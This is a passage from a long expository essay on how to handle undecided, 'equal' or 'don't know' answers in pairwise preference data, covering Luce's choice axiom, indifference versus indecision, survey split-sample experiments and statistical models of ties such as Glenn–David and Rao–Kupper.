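| Second hundred | 9 | 21 | 70 | 30% |
| All 200 | 90 | 30 | 80 | 60% |

Dropping the 80 undecided answers leaves 90 for A out of 120, or 75%, although A would get only 60% if all the judges had to choose. For either kind of judge alone, dropping the undecided answers gives the right share. The pooled figure is wrong because the second hundred judges are half of the total but give only a quarter of the decisive answers.

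In general, dropping weights each judge by how often that judge names a winner. Write *p* for a judge's probability of picking A in a forced choice and *w* for the judge's probability of naming a winner. If every judge obeys the axiom, A's share after dropping is

average of *p* + (covariance of *p* and *w*) / (average of *w*).

The covariance measures whether judges who favour A also tend to be decisive. Here it is 0.09 and the average of *w* is 0.6, so dropping undecided answers adds 0.09/0.6, or 15 percentage points. Dropping them gives the right answer for a mixed group if decisiveness is unrelated to preference. The trained tasters and novices violated this condition too, but less severely.

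Differences between people can produce the red-bus problem too. In an example from Chierichetti and colleagues, half the population likes cycling best. The other half prefers buses and splits evenly over which of two buses they like better. Nobody's preferences change from day to day. With one bus available, the bus and the bicycle get 50% each. With both buses available, the bicycle keeps its 50% and the buses get 25% each. An analyst who sees only these totals can't tell whether people have fixed, differing tastes or whether each person's liking for buses rises and falls.

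One remedy is to fit a mixture model, in which the analyst assumes several groups of people, each with its own strengths, and estimates the strengths and group sizes together. Chierichetti and colleagues cite a proof by McFadden and Train that such mixtures can approximate any model of noisy scores as closely as one likes. But the analyst needs many answers from each judge to see who declines often and what those judges prefer when they do choose. If each of the 200 judges above answers only once, the analyst has just the totals of 90 votes for A, 30 for B and 80 for neither.

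The problem is probably common wherever analysts pool many people's judgments, as they do when training AI. According to *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences, the axiom "fails systematically when preferences are heterogeneous across users or contexts".

### The case for the axiom

A defender of Luce's axiom can reply that it applies to distinct, well-described options, and that a red bus and a blue bus are one option counted twice. On this view, Debreu's listener is choosing between two pieces of music, and the axiom can hold for that choice. Gul and colleagues partly agree, accepting that the Luce model would hold in their examples if one described the options by what drives the choice: bus or train, first destination or second.

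They developed a model in which a person first chooses a feature by the ratio rule and then chooses among the options that have it. If "bus" has a value of 3 and "train" has a value of 2, the train is chosen 40% of the time, however many colours of bus there are. *The Luce model with replicas* (Faro, 2023) offers a simpler version of Luce's model that also handles the red-bus example. But Faro's model still implies that if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X beats Z at least as often as X beats Y. The laptop choices break that rule, so allowing for replicas does not solve every problem of similarity.

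The reply also depends on deciding which options are really the same, which Gul and colleagues point out is rarely clear-cut. Some commuters may care about colour. If the analyst declares two options to be duplicates whenever the axiom fails, the axiom can never be wrong. Gul and colleagues avoid this by defining two options as duplicates if replacing one with the other never changes the probability of choosing anything else, which a researcher can test by varying the menu.

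Even if the defenders are right about buses, their reply does not justify dropping "don't know". If D overlaps with B, the three answers are not distinct options and the axiom does not apply to them. An analyst would first have to know that D is equally similar to A and B, and can't learn this from the answers to a single question. For example, the shares of 56%, 32% and 12% came from a nested logit in which A would win 60% of forced choices. The ratio rule fits the same shares exactly, with strengths of 56, 32 and 12, but implies that A would win 64%. A nested logit with D in a nest with A, and θ again 0.5, also fits them exactly with different strengths, and implies 66%.

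## Do "equal", "cannot tell" and "neither" mean the same thing?

Dropping undecided answers is safe or unsafe depending on how the people who gave them would have chosen, and that depends on why they declined. A taster who names neither of two wines may be in any of these states:

- Indifference: she has compared the wines and values them equally.
- A difference too small to notice: one wine is slightly more to her taste, but not by enough for her to tell.
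- No settled comparison: she knows too little about wine to judge, or one wine smells better and the other tastes better, and she can't weigh smell against taste.
- Rejection: she would drink neither.

A respondent's answer may not show whether she detects no difference between the options or is torn between them. She might say "equal" or "cannot tell" in either case.

### Differences too small to notice

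Economists usually assume that indifference is transitive, meaning that someone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956), published before Luce proposed his choice axiom, challenged this assumption with the example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups of coffee, and the sugar increases from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups. If indifference were transitive, this person would be indifferent between the first cup and the last, despite preferring one cube to five.

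Luce's alternative is a semiorder. In its simplest form, each option has a utility, and a person prefers A to B only if A's utility exceeds B's by more than a threshold, δ. If δ is 1 and three cups have utilities of 2, 1.4 and 0.8, the person can't separate the first from the second or the second from the third, but prefers the first to the third.

Tiny differences matter when an analyst chains comparisons. Suppose there are 401 cups, each slightly sweeter than the last, and people compare only neighbouring cups and always answer "equal". Dropping these answers leaves no data. Counting each one as half a win for each cup gives log-odds of 0 for every pair, and because log-odds add along a chain in the Bradley–Terry model, the first and last cups are rated equal. In a forced choice, perhaps 50.5% of people would have picked the less sweet cup in each pair. That is a log-odds of 0.02 per pair,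 but over 400 pairs it adds up to 8, or odds of about 3,000 to 1 in favour of the first cup over the last.

### Options a person cannot compare

Standard theory also assumes that preferences are complete: for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. Some economists have questioned this, including Robert Aumann in 1962. Danan (2005) explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that if preferences can be incomplete, picking A over B no longer shows that someone likes A at least as much as B, because a person who can't compare them may still pick one.

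The small-improvement test is one way to tell the two apart. Suppose someone can't choose between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo, and the Lisbon employer then adds $100 a year. If she was indifferent, she should now take the Lisbon job, since the two were equally good before the raise. If she still can't choose, she was not indifferent.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices can reveal this distinction. They define a person as indifferent between two options only if both compare in the same way with every other option. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, illustrate the distinction with three options that each have two scores. X has scores of 0 and 5, Y has 5 and 0, and Z has 6 and 1. A judge who prefers an option only when it is better on both scores can't rank X against Y. The judge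 prefers Z to Y but can't rank Z against X, so X and Y are incomparable rather than equal.

This distinction is partly a matter of definition. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that if some incomplete ranking explains a person's choices, so does one that meets Eliaz and Ok's condition for separating indifference from indecision, so the condition places no extra restriction on choices alone.

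The small-improvement test can also make an unnoticeable difference look like a missing comparison. If the Lisbon job is worth slightly less than the Oslo job, a small raise may leave the gap below the threshold δ. But two options that a person can't tell apart differ by at most δ, so a raise worth more than 2δ always makes the difference noticeable. A researcher could increase the raise in steps, and someone who still can't choose at $10,000 probably has a problem other than failing to notice a small difference.

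### Reading the reason from repeated choices

Often a researcher cannot offer a bonus and has only a record of people sometimes picking one option and sometimes the other. In 1959, Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak considered treating every such reversal as indifference, but warned that this would probably make indifference "all-pervasive" (quoted in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis*, 2024).

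Ok and Tserenjigmid propose more demanding tests for indifference and indecision. Choices pass the test for indifference if some complete ranking explains them, meaning that from every menu the person sometimes picks each of the top-ranked options and never picks anything else. For example, a person passes if they split evenly between X and Y and always pick either one over Z. They fail if they split evenly between X and Y and between X and Z but always pick Y over Z, because X can't be equal to both when Y is better than Z. More plausibly, this person can't compare X with the other two. The test for indecision allows this because it requires only that the person sometimes picks each option that no other option on the menu beats.

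A person may also have a clear favourite but occasionally try something else. Suppose someone picks the best option on any menu 90% of the time and the second best 10% of the time. With three options, the person picks the worst in 10% of its pairwise comparisons with each of the others, but never when all three are available. This pattern fails the tests for indifference and indecision but passes Ok and Tserenjigmid's test for experimentation, in which people try lower-ranked options less often.

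The tests for indifference and indecision depend only on whether a person ever picks an option, not how often. Someone who picks X over Y 99% of the time can pass the indifference test as easily as someone who splits evenly, although the 1% is more likely to be a slip. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore describe passing as necessary but not sufficient. This limitation is severe for comparison data because every option has some chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry model. Anyone who follows the model passes the indifference test, whatever the options' strengths, and also passes the experimentation test. A finite record also cannot establish that a person never picks an option. If A wins 100 comparisons out of 100, its true chance of winning could still be 97%.

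### Letting people choose both, or pay to wait

Experimenters can learn more by giving people different ways not to choose. In *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (Gerasimou, 2021), 282 people chose from 50 menus, each with two to four bundles of gift cards worth £20, and could select several bundles from a menu. At the end, one randomly drawn menu determined the reward. Anyone who had selected everything on it received a bundle at random, while the others made a final choice and lost £1.20 if they chose a bundle they had not selected earlier. Half the participants could also answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost them £0.30 if that menu was drawn.

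A person who is indifferent between bundles loses nothing by selecting all of them and letting chance decide which one they get. A person with a preference who does this risks getting a worse bundle, and a person who can't compare the bundles may pay to postpone the choice.

| Menus of two bundles | Chose one | Chose both | Postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could postpone | 74.5% | 13.5% | 12.0% |
| Could not postpone | 83.8% | 16.2% | – |

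If the two groups were otherwise alike, removing the option to postpone turned about three-quarters of the postponements into choices of a single bundle and the rest into "both". So some of the people in the second group who selected both bundles were probably undecided rather than indifferent.

Gerasimou then looked for the preferences that best explained each person's choices, and counted them as an explanation if at most 10 of the 50 choices had to change to fit. Simulated people who chose at random always needed at least 18 changes. In the group that could postpone, complete preferences best explained 24% of people and incomplete preferences 33%, with ties counted as complete. Neither kind explained the remaining people, about 42%, well.

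In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) also let people postpone a choice at a small cost, this time between lotteries, and concluded that preferences are significantly incomplete. But paying to wait is an imperfect sign of indecision, because people who expect to be just as torn tomorrow have no reason to pay, and people with a clear preference today might pay in case it changes.

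*Revealed preferences under uncertainty* reports another experiment, on indecision that comes from missing knowledge. In the theory tested, a person considers several probabilities for an uncertain event and prefers one bet to another only if it is better under all of them. About half the participants made choices that fit this theory but not theories with complete preferences.

### What each state implies for the analyst

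The states should produce undecided answers in different places, and each needs a different treatment. "Forced choice" in the table means what the undecided people would do if they had to name a winner.

| Reason for declining | Most common when | In a forced choice | Treatment that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | The options are equally good, at any level of quality | Even split | Half-win rule |
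| Unnoticeable difference | The gap is small | Slight lean to the better option | Neither |
| Missing knowledge | The question is hard or the judge inexpert | Guessing | Depends on the aim |
| Conflicting criteria | Each option is much better in some way | Depends on the tie-breaker | Neither |
| Rejection | Both options are poor | Same odds as among other people | Dropping |

When people are undecided because the difference is too small to notice, the right answer lies between the results of dropping undecided answers and counting each as half a win for both options. Suppose A is better than B by half a unit on average, each judgment includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one unit, and people name a winner only if they perceive a gap of more than half a unit. Then 50% name A, 16% name B and 34% are undecided. If everyone has to choose and goes by whatever slight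 difference they perceive, A gets 69%. Dropping the undecided answers gives A 76%, and counting them as half-wins gives A 67%.

When respondents don't know enough to compare the options, how to treat their answers depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. The half-win rule, which counts each answer as half a win for each option, fits a forced choice, where people who know nothing about either option would guess. Dropping the answers gives a better estimate of informed opinion if these people would judge like everyone else once they had learned enough.

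A model that gives each option a single score cannot distinguish conflict from indifference. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, separate the two by keeping separate totals of a person's reasons for A and reasons for B. If both totals are low, as when a runaway trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, the person is indifferent. If both are high and close together, as when it will hit either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers, the person is in conflict. Totals of 0.10 and 0.05 differ by as much as totals of 0.50 and 0.45, but under the thresholds used in some of Flanigan and Si's simulations, the first pair counts as indifference and the second as conflict.

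People who feel conflicted might toss a coin when forced to choose, or decide by the consideration that matters most to them. Coin tosses would fit the half-win rule. But if they all decide by the same consideration, every undecided answer goes to the same option, and neither simple rule can account for this.

Dropping "neither" answers is most justified when they mean that people reject both options. If people judge both options against the same fixed standard, "neither" acts like the constant third option, D, in the ratio rule, and dropping it leaves the odds between A and B correct. In the earlier example where 71% of people declined, the half-win rule would give A 53% instead of the correct 60%.

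### A test with kidney patients

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested both simple rules by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. One group of 62 people could answer "flip a coin", while another 60 had to pick a patient. Everyone answered the same 15 questions.

In the forced group, the more popular patient received 751 of 900 votes, or 83%. In the other group, the more popular patient received 581 votes, the less popular one 74 and the coin 275. Dropping the coin flips gives the more popular patient 89%, and the half-win rule gives 77%. The researchers rejected both rules in statistical tests, but pooling 15 answers from each person as if they came from separate people makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

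The forced-choice result lies between the results of dropping undecided answers and counting each as half a win, as we would expect if many people declined to choose because the difference seemed small. To match it, about 71% of the 275 undecided answers would have to go to the more popular patient. A mixture of reasons could produce the same figure. In McElfresh and colleagues' model of forced choice, an undecided person sometimes reconsiders until a winner emerges, which favours dropping, and otherwise picks at random, which favours the half-win rule. For this model to match the pooled totals, a little over half of the undecided answers would have to come from reconsidering.

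A second survey investigated the reasons directly. Each participant answered 40 questions, and the researchers fitted several models to half of the answers from each of the 106 people who used the coin at least once. For 29 people, the best fit was a model in which they decline to choose when the gap between the patients is small. For 22, it was one in which they decline when both patients are attractive candidates, and for 8, one in which they decline when both are poor candidates. A strict model of conflict, in which people choose only if one patient is better in every respect, fitted best for nobody. A neural network, which doesn't identify a reason, did best for 30. These classifications are rough because there were only 20 answers to fit per person, but they give little support to the idea that an undecided answer means the same thing for everyone. They also show that a high rate of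 undecided answers need not mean that the options are bad.

### Do people use the labels consistently?

A sceptic can object that sorting undecided answers by label is pointless, because people don't use the labels as the analyst intends. Some may press "equal" just to get to the next question, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that people may overuse an undecided option to avoid the effort of deciding. In the kidney study, "flip a coin" could also express a view about fairness. McElfresh and colleagues report that when one patient has three drinks a week and the other four, people forced to choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most prefer the coin flip when it is offered. They may see the difference but think it shouldn't decide who gets a kidney.

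Better questions can recover some of the information lost in the labels. Gerasimou's participants had a financial reason to distinguish "both" from "not now". Among those whose choices best fitted incomplete preferences, nearly two-thirds showed indifference between some bundles and indecision between others. In an ordinary survey, a researcher could ask undecided people whether either option would be acceptable, to identify rejection. Asking whether more information would help would separate missing knowledge from conflict. The researcher could then slightly improve one option to help identify indifference.

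Separate buttons for indifference and conflict may add little if the analyst already knows a lot about the options. Flanigan and Si simulated people who weigh five known features, and an algorithm chose which questions to ask them to learn the weights. In one setting, after 100 questions, the error in the weights was 0.34 when the algorithm dropped undecided answers and 0.014 when it used them (the maximum possible error is 2). A single "undecided" button worked almost as well as separate buttons, perhaps because the algorithm could often infer from the features why a person was undecided. But the simulated people reported their states accurately apart from some noise, and real people may not.

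Even with perfect labels, an analyst would not know how to rank options that people can't compare. Burone and Decancq (2026) show in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* that, for measures of well-being, any method of producing a complete ranking from incomplete preferences involves a value judgment. The half-win rule involves such a judgment when it counts a person's being torn between A and B as evidence that the two are equally good.

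## Do people choose differently when they may say "don't know"?

The kidney study compared people who had to pick a patient with people who could flip a coin instead. Survey researchers call this design a split sample. They divide people at random and ask both halves the same question, but offer "don't know" to only one half. In the example of 48 answers for A, 32 for B and 20 undecided, A gets 60% of the decisive answers. Under Luce's axiom, A should also get 60% of all the answers in the half that wasn't offered "don't know".

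The other design is a push question, which asks undecided people which way they lean. If the axiom holds and nobody else would change their answer, the 20 undecided people should split about 12 to 8. Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science compares the push question to the run-off in a two-round election. But everyone votes again in a run-off, whereas pollsters usually ask only the undecided people again and keep the other 80 people's first answers.

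The two designs detect different failures. The table gives A's share in three imaginary cases.

| | Decisive answers | Undecided, when pushed | Everyone, after the push | Separate forced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The axiom holds | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A's supporters decline more often | 54% | 82% | 60% | 60% |
| Offering "don't know" changes minds | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |

The middle row is the earlier example, in which 30% of A's supporters and 10% of B's decline, so the undecided split 18 to 4 when pushed. In the last row, offering "don't know" has moved some people from B to A. Because they named a winner, they are never asked the push question, and the change shows up only when their group is compared with the forced group. A researcher can tell all three cases apart by pushing the undecided in one half of a split sample and forcing a choice in the other.

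Answers that people are pushed into giving may have little value, however. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) quotes a respondent who answered "don't know" to a question about the estate tax and later met the same question without that option. The respondent wanted the second answer treated as "forced and therefore invalid". Market researchers sometimes reverse the order with a "dual response" format, in which people first make a forced choice and then choose again with a no-choice option available (Brazell, Diener and colleagues, 2006, *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs*). The researcher learns which product each person prefers, even if the person would buy neither, without asking anyone to retract a "don't know".

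### Shoppers who may buy nothing

Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, asked 300 students to imagine shopping at a sale, where they could buy a product on display or go to another store. Everyone first looked over the same five products, so that the display would not teach some students more about the market than others. Each of the four groups below had about 75 students, and the shares are for laptops.

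| On display | Bought the first | Bought the second | Bought nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attractive laptop | 68% | – | 32% |
| Two equally attractive, with large differences | 24% | 28% | 48% |
| Two equally attractive, with small differences | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| One attractive and one inferior | 82% | 6% | 12% |

The ratio rule fits these shares badly. If one laptop has a strength of 68 and buying nothing has a strength of 32, adding a second laptop as strong as the first should reduce the share who buy nothing to 32/168, or 19%. That share instead rose to almost half. The rise violates regularity, so nested logit can't explain it either. Across four kinds of product, a second attractive option raised the share who bought nothing by 12 percentage points on average, and an inferior one lowered it by 19.

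Dhar's explanation is that people choose only when one option is clearly ahead. In another of his experiments, 30 students thought aloud while choosing. They declined to choose 44% of the time when the two products were equally attractive and 22% of the time when one was clearly better. When they declined, they had voiced about the same number of favourable thoughts about each product. Asking students to first rate how each feature affected their choice raised the share who declined by 17 percentage points, even though the products were unchanged. An analyst who treats "don't know" as an option with a constant strength would mistake this rise for a fall in the quality of both products.

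Forty large replications of experiments on conflict and putting off a choice, with 26,703 participants in total, later cast doubt on whether these effects are robust. They included the comparison between one option and two. Dhar's experiments also had no group that had to buy, so they test the odds of buying a laptop against buying nothing, but not the odds of choosing one laptop over another.

In a 2003 paper, Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson compared forced choices with choices that people could decline. They found that the chance to decline strengthened the attraction effect, weakened the compromise effect and reduced the share of choices that went to options that were average in every respect. The compromise effect is the advantage an option gets from lying between two extremes, as a mid-priced camera does between a cheap one and an expensive one. They argue that a middling option is a safe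 pick for people who have to choose and can't decide, and that many of these people decline when they can. If so, dropping the undecided answers would make the middling option look less popular than it is in a forced choice.

Only part of this carries over to pairwise comparisons. A pair has no middle option, so the compromise effect doesn't arise, but one of the two options can still be average in every respect. The attraction effect also needs a third option, and its importance outside the laboratory is in doubt. *The Limits of Attraction* (2016) counts only five studies that found it with anything more natural than highly stylized descriptions, such as a television reduced to a price and a picture-quality score.

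A no-choice option can also change choices when nobody takes it. Parker and Schrift (2011), in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, argue that people who must choose ask which option is best, while people who may decline also ask whether each option is acceptable. They found that people who could decline gave more weight to features close to their minimum requirements. Suppose that laptop A is faster, laptop B has a longer battery life, and A's battery lasts barely long enough for a working day. A buyer who may decline will probably worry more about A's battery and lean further towards B. If everyone still buys one of the two, the analyst has no undecided buyers to drop or press for a choice, but the odds of choosing A over B still differ from those in a forced choice.

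### Opinion polls with and without "don't know"

Many polling organisations leave "don't know" off their policy questions. According to Elkjær and Wlezien, these organisations largely follow a 2002 paper by Jon Krosnick and colleagues, who analysed face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering "don't know" encourages satisficing, which means settling for an easy answer instead of working out one's opinion. When the option was offered, fewer people gave an opinion, and the quality of the remaining answers did not improve. On this theory, people who choose "don't know" have opinions much like everyone else's, so leaving them out should not change the balance between the two sides.

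Two other accounts predict that offering "don't know" shifts the result. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on major issues and answer at random. If so, forcing a choice pulls the result towards 50–50, and offering "don't know" widens the leading side's lead. Adam Berinsky found in 2004 that some people say "don't know" to avoid giving a socially unacceptable answer on issues such as racial integration. People who hold the unacceptable view then say "don't know" more often, and leaving them out of the count exaggerates support for the acceptable one.

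Elkjær and Wlezien compared these theories in a split sample of 4,810 Americans from an online panel in late 2022. They asked everyone whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and gave about half of them a "don't know" option. Everyone could skip questions. People without the option skipped 10 times out of 19,240, while those with it skipped or answered "don't know" 2,868 times, or 15% of the time. A survey that lets people skip but has no "don't know" button is therefore close to a forced choice, at least in online panels. The rate of "don't know" ranged from about 6% on the easiest question to 38.5% on the estate tax.

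The balance of opinion hardly changed, even though so many people declined to choose. Among people who picked a side, the leading side's share was on average one percentage point higher than in the forced half, which is within the sampling error. The largest change that went beyond sampling error was three points, on COVID vaccine mandates (p = 0.04). But with eight questions, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a third of the time.

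The half-win rule would have been about as accurate as dropping the undecided answers. Average support for the policies was 67.3% among respondents who had to choose and 58.8% among those who could say "don't know". Adding half of the 15% who were undecided to the second figure gives about 66.3%, which is one point too low, while dropping them gives a figure one point too high. In the kidney study, the result from forced choices also fell between the estimates from the two rules.

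On some issues, results changed more than average among people who knew little about politics. Elkjær and Wlezien asked five factual questions and compared the 18% of respondents who got at most one right with the 36% who got at least four right. When "don't know" was available, more than 20% of the first group's answers were undecided, against about 10% of the second's. Among the least informed, offering "don't know" and excluding the undecided moved the result by 5.6 points on an infrastructure bill, 7.2 on abortion and 10 on the estate tax, each time away from an even split. The best-informed respondents' results hardly changed on these questions. On infrastructure and abortion, the shift reversed which group appeared more supportive. This pattern did not appear for capital gains tax, border security or vaccine mandates.

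Guessing explains much of this, but probably not all of it. On the estate tax, the least informed people split almost evenly when they had to choose, but when "don't know" was available, only 39% of those who named a side favoured keeping the tax. If half of the least informed had no opinion and guessed at random, the forced result would be 44.5%, midway between 39% and 50%. To reach 50%, the people without an opinion would have to lean towards keeping the tax. They may have relied on some simple cue, which Elkjær and Wlezien consider possible, or the gap may be due to chance, since the 10-point estimate has a margin of error of about eight points.

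Respondents' confidence is also evidence against satisficing as the whole explanation. People who chose a side when they could have said "don't know" were surer of their answers than the half who had to choose, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. We would have little reason to expect this difference if people declined only to save effort. It suggests that "don't know" mostly removes people who are unsure. A pollster who wants the views of people with an opinion may therefore do better to offer "don't know" and exclude those answers than to force a choice. A pollster who wants to predict a vote in which everyone takes part needs the forced result.

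### Answers that change when the question is repeated

Both designs treat the forced choice as the standard, but forced answers are unstable. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) asked people to choose between two options, typically imaginary political candidates, and repeated the question after a few similar ones. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer within minutes. The rate seems to have been similar for generations. In a 1948 survey that asked people how they would vote and asked again a month later, between 11% and 33% changed their answer.

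If a person picks A with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance of two different answers is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

Someone who tosses a coin changes their answer 50% of the time, and someone who always gives the same answer never does. A rate of 23% could mean either that everyone gives their usual answer about 87% of the time or that 46% of people toss coins and the rest never change their answer. Dropping the undecided would remove most of the changed answers only if something like the second case were true and the coin-tossers were the people who decline to choose. If 20 people in 100 decline when they can and would otherwise toss a coin, they account for only about 10 of the 23 changed answers.

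Near-indifference explains some of the rest. In a survey of 506 people reported in Jenke and King's supplementary appendix (2026), answers changed more often the more features the two candidates shared. But even when the candidates differed in all six features, including party, age and education, about 20% of people changed their answer. Jenke and King conclude that some randomness remains however strong the preference is. They cite experiments on "probability matching", in which someone who is 70% sure that A is better picks A only 70% of the time, and so would change answers 42% of the time.

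The 20% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Two candidates who differ in every feature can be equally attractive to a voter if one belongs to the voter's party and the other has personal qualities the voter admires. Many of the people who wavered may have been torn between candidates with different merits. A better test would be to measure how strongly each person prefers one candidate and check whether the instability disappears when the preference is strong.

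### The Hausman–McFadden test

An analyst whose data come only from a question that offered "don't know" can't compare the answers with forced choices. In 1984 the economists Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden proposed a test that seems not to need that comparison. The analyst fits the ratio rule to all the answers, then removes one option and everyone who chose it, and fits the rule again. If the rule is right, the two fits estimate the same quantities and should differ only by sampling error.

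For a single quantity, such as the effect of price on the log-odds, the test statistic is

(*b*₂ − *b*₁)² / (*V*₂ − *V*₁),

where *b*₁ and *V*₁ are the estimate and its variance from all the answers, and *b*₂ and *V*₂ are those from the reduced set. A value above 3.84 counts as evidence against the rule. Suppose the full fit gives 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10, and the reduced fit gives 0.65 with a standard error of 0.13. The statistic is 0.15² / (0.13² − 0.10²), or about 3.3, so the test doesn't reject the rule.

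The test can't detect anything with only one pair. If 48 people say A, 32 say B and 20 say "don't know", the estimated odds of A over B are 48 to 32 whether or not the analyst removes the 20. The two fits can differ only if the model shares parameters across several questions or kinds of people, for instance by giving "don't know" the same strength in every pair.

*IIA is a statistical, not counterfactual, assumption* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the test compares the odds in the whole sample with the odds among people who did not choose the deleted option. Neither figure describes what those people would do if the option were unavailable. Removing the "don't know" answers cannot change the ratio of A answers to B answers, whether or not people obey Luce's axiom. So the test can only check whether one formula, with one set of estimates, fits both sets of answers.

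Passing the test therefore gives an analyst little reason to drop undecided answers. Models that fit the same answers exactly can still imply different forced choices, as the nested logit examples showed. Failing the test doesn't show that dropping is wrong, either. Suppose that in every pair, supporters of the two options decline at the same rate, but this rate is lower when one option is far better. Dropping undecided answers then gives the right odds for every pair, but a model with a constant strength for "don't know" fits badly, and the test will reject it with enough data.

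### How many answers a test needs

Luce himself doubted that most experiments could test his axiom. Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Average choice*, report his calculation that a reliable test would need several thousand observations. The difficulty is that the axiom concerns ratios, and a ratio is hard to estimate when its denominator is small. If *n* people choose and the shares of A and B are *p* and *q*, the variance of the estimated ratio of A to B is roughly

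(*p* / *q*²)(1 + *p* / *q*) / *n*.

The variance of the estimated ratio is 4/*n* when the shares are 50% and 50%, and 900/*n* when they are 90% and 10%, where *n* is the number of answers. Part of this increase comes from the ratio growing from 1 to 9. On the log-odds scale, the variance rises from 4/*n* to about 11/*n*, so a 90/10 pair needs almost three times as many answers as a 50/50 pair for the same precision.

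Ahn and his co-authors propose a test that uses averages instead of ratios. Suppose the options are cups of coffee described by their amounts of sugar and milk. If a menu is split in two, the average cup chosen from the whole menu must lie on the straight line between the average cups chosen from each part. Averages are easier to estimate than ratios, but the test can't include "don't know" because that answer can't be described by amounts of sugar and milk.

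Arjun Seshadri and Johan Ugander proved in 2019 that any test of the axiom across all possible menus needs a number of answers that grows exponentially with the number of options, if the risk of error is to be low. They also found that far fewer answers can be enough if the researcher looks for violations only in particular menus, such as pairs. An analyst deciding whether to drop "don't know" needs only two menus for each pair.

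Even then, the sample size depends heavily on the design. In the example where 30% of A's supporters and 10% of B's decline to choose, a split sample has to distinguish 54% support for A from 60%. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, it needs about 1,160 people in each half. A push question has to distinguish 54% from 82%, so about 150 people in total would be enough. It needs fewer people because it measures the undecided directly, whereas a split sample measures only their effect on the total. This advantage holds only if people answer a push question as they would have answered a forced choice.

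Most researchers can't afford to collect enough answers to detect small shifts. To detect a one-point change like the average in Elkjær and Wlezien's survey, a split sample would need about 37,000 answers in each half, roughly twice as many as they had. A researcher with many pairs and few answers for each can pool the answers and test for a single tendency, such as whether dropping "don't know" answers exaggerates the leading option's share. But the pooled result will miss errors that favour the leader in some pairs and the other option in others.

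An analyst who can't ask more questions can still compare the judges who often decline with those who seldom do, if each judge has answered many comparisons. A few dozen answers from each group would reveal a gap as wide as the one between the two types of judge in the earlier example. Such a gap would be a clear warning against pooling the judges and dropping their undecided answers.

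## How can a statistical model keep ties?

A model that keeps ties needs a rule for how often two options tie, given their strengths. Between 1960 and 1970, statisticians published three rules, which differ on whether an analyst may drop the ties. The comparison here assumes that, in the example with 48 answers for A and 32 for B, the 20 undecided people all said the options were equal.

### A threshold for noticing a difference

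W. A. Glenn and H. A. David adapted Thurstone's model in 1960. The thesis in which the idea first appeared, *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), points out that a model without ties assumes that judges can perceive every difference, however small. In the Glenn–David model, a judge feels a difference between A and B equal to the true gap in their scores, *g*, plus normally distributed noise. The judge declares a tie if the felt difference lies between −τ and τ, where τ is a threshold. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that it falls below *x*, then

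P(A wins) = Φ(*g* − τ)

P(B wins) = Φ(−*g* − τ),

and the rest of the probability goes to ties.

*A Comparison of Two Scaling Procedures in Paired-Comparison Experiments Involving Ties* (Weng, 1960) describes how to estimate *g* and τ by giving all the ties to each option in turn. A has 68% and B has 52% when each is given all the ties. These shares correspond to *g* + τ = 0.468 and τ − *g* = 0.050, so *g* is 0.209 and τ is 0.259. If people who have to choose go by whatever difference they feel, the threshold τ becomes zero and A's share is Φ(0.209), or 58.3%.

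In 1967, P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper kept the threshold but gave the noise a logistic distribution, which is the distribution of the difference between two independent Gumbel noises. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds versions of DPO on this model and on Davidson's. It quotes Rao and Kupper's reason for the threshold, which is that some judges' "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to detect small differences.

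Write the threshold as ln *t*, where *t* is at least 1. The gap in scores is ln *a* − ln *b*, so A wins when the noise exceeds ln *t* − ln *a* + ln *b*, which is ln(*tb*/*a*). Logistic noise exceeds *x* with probability 1/(1 + e^*x*), so

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + *tb*/*a*) = *a* / (*a* + *tb*).

A therefore wins as often as it would beat an option *t* times as strong as B in the Bradley–Terry model. In the same way, B wins with probability *b* / (*b* + *ta*). Subtracting both from 1 leaves

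P(tie) = (*t*² − 1)*ab* / [(*a* + *tb*)(*b* + *ta*)].

Two equal options tie with probability (*t* − 1)/(*t* + 1), and if *t* is 1 there are no ties.

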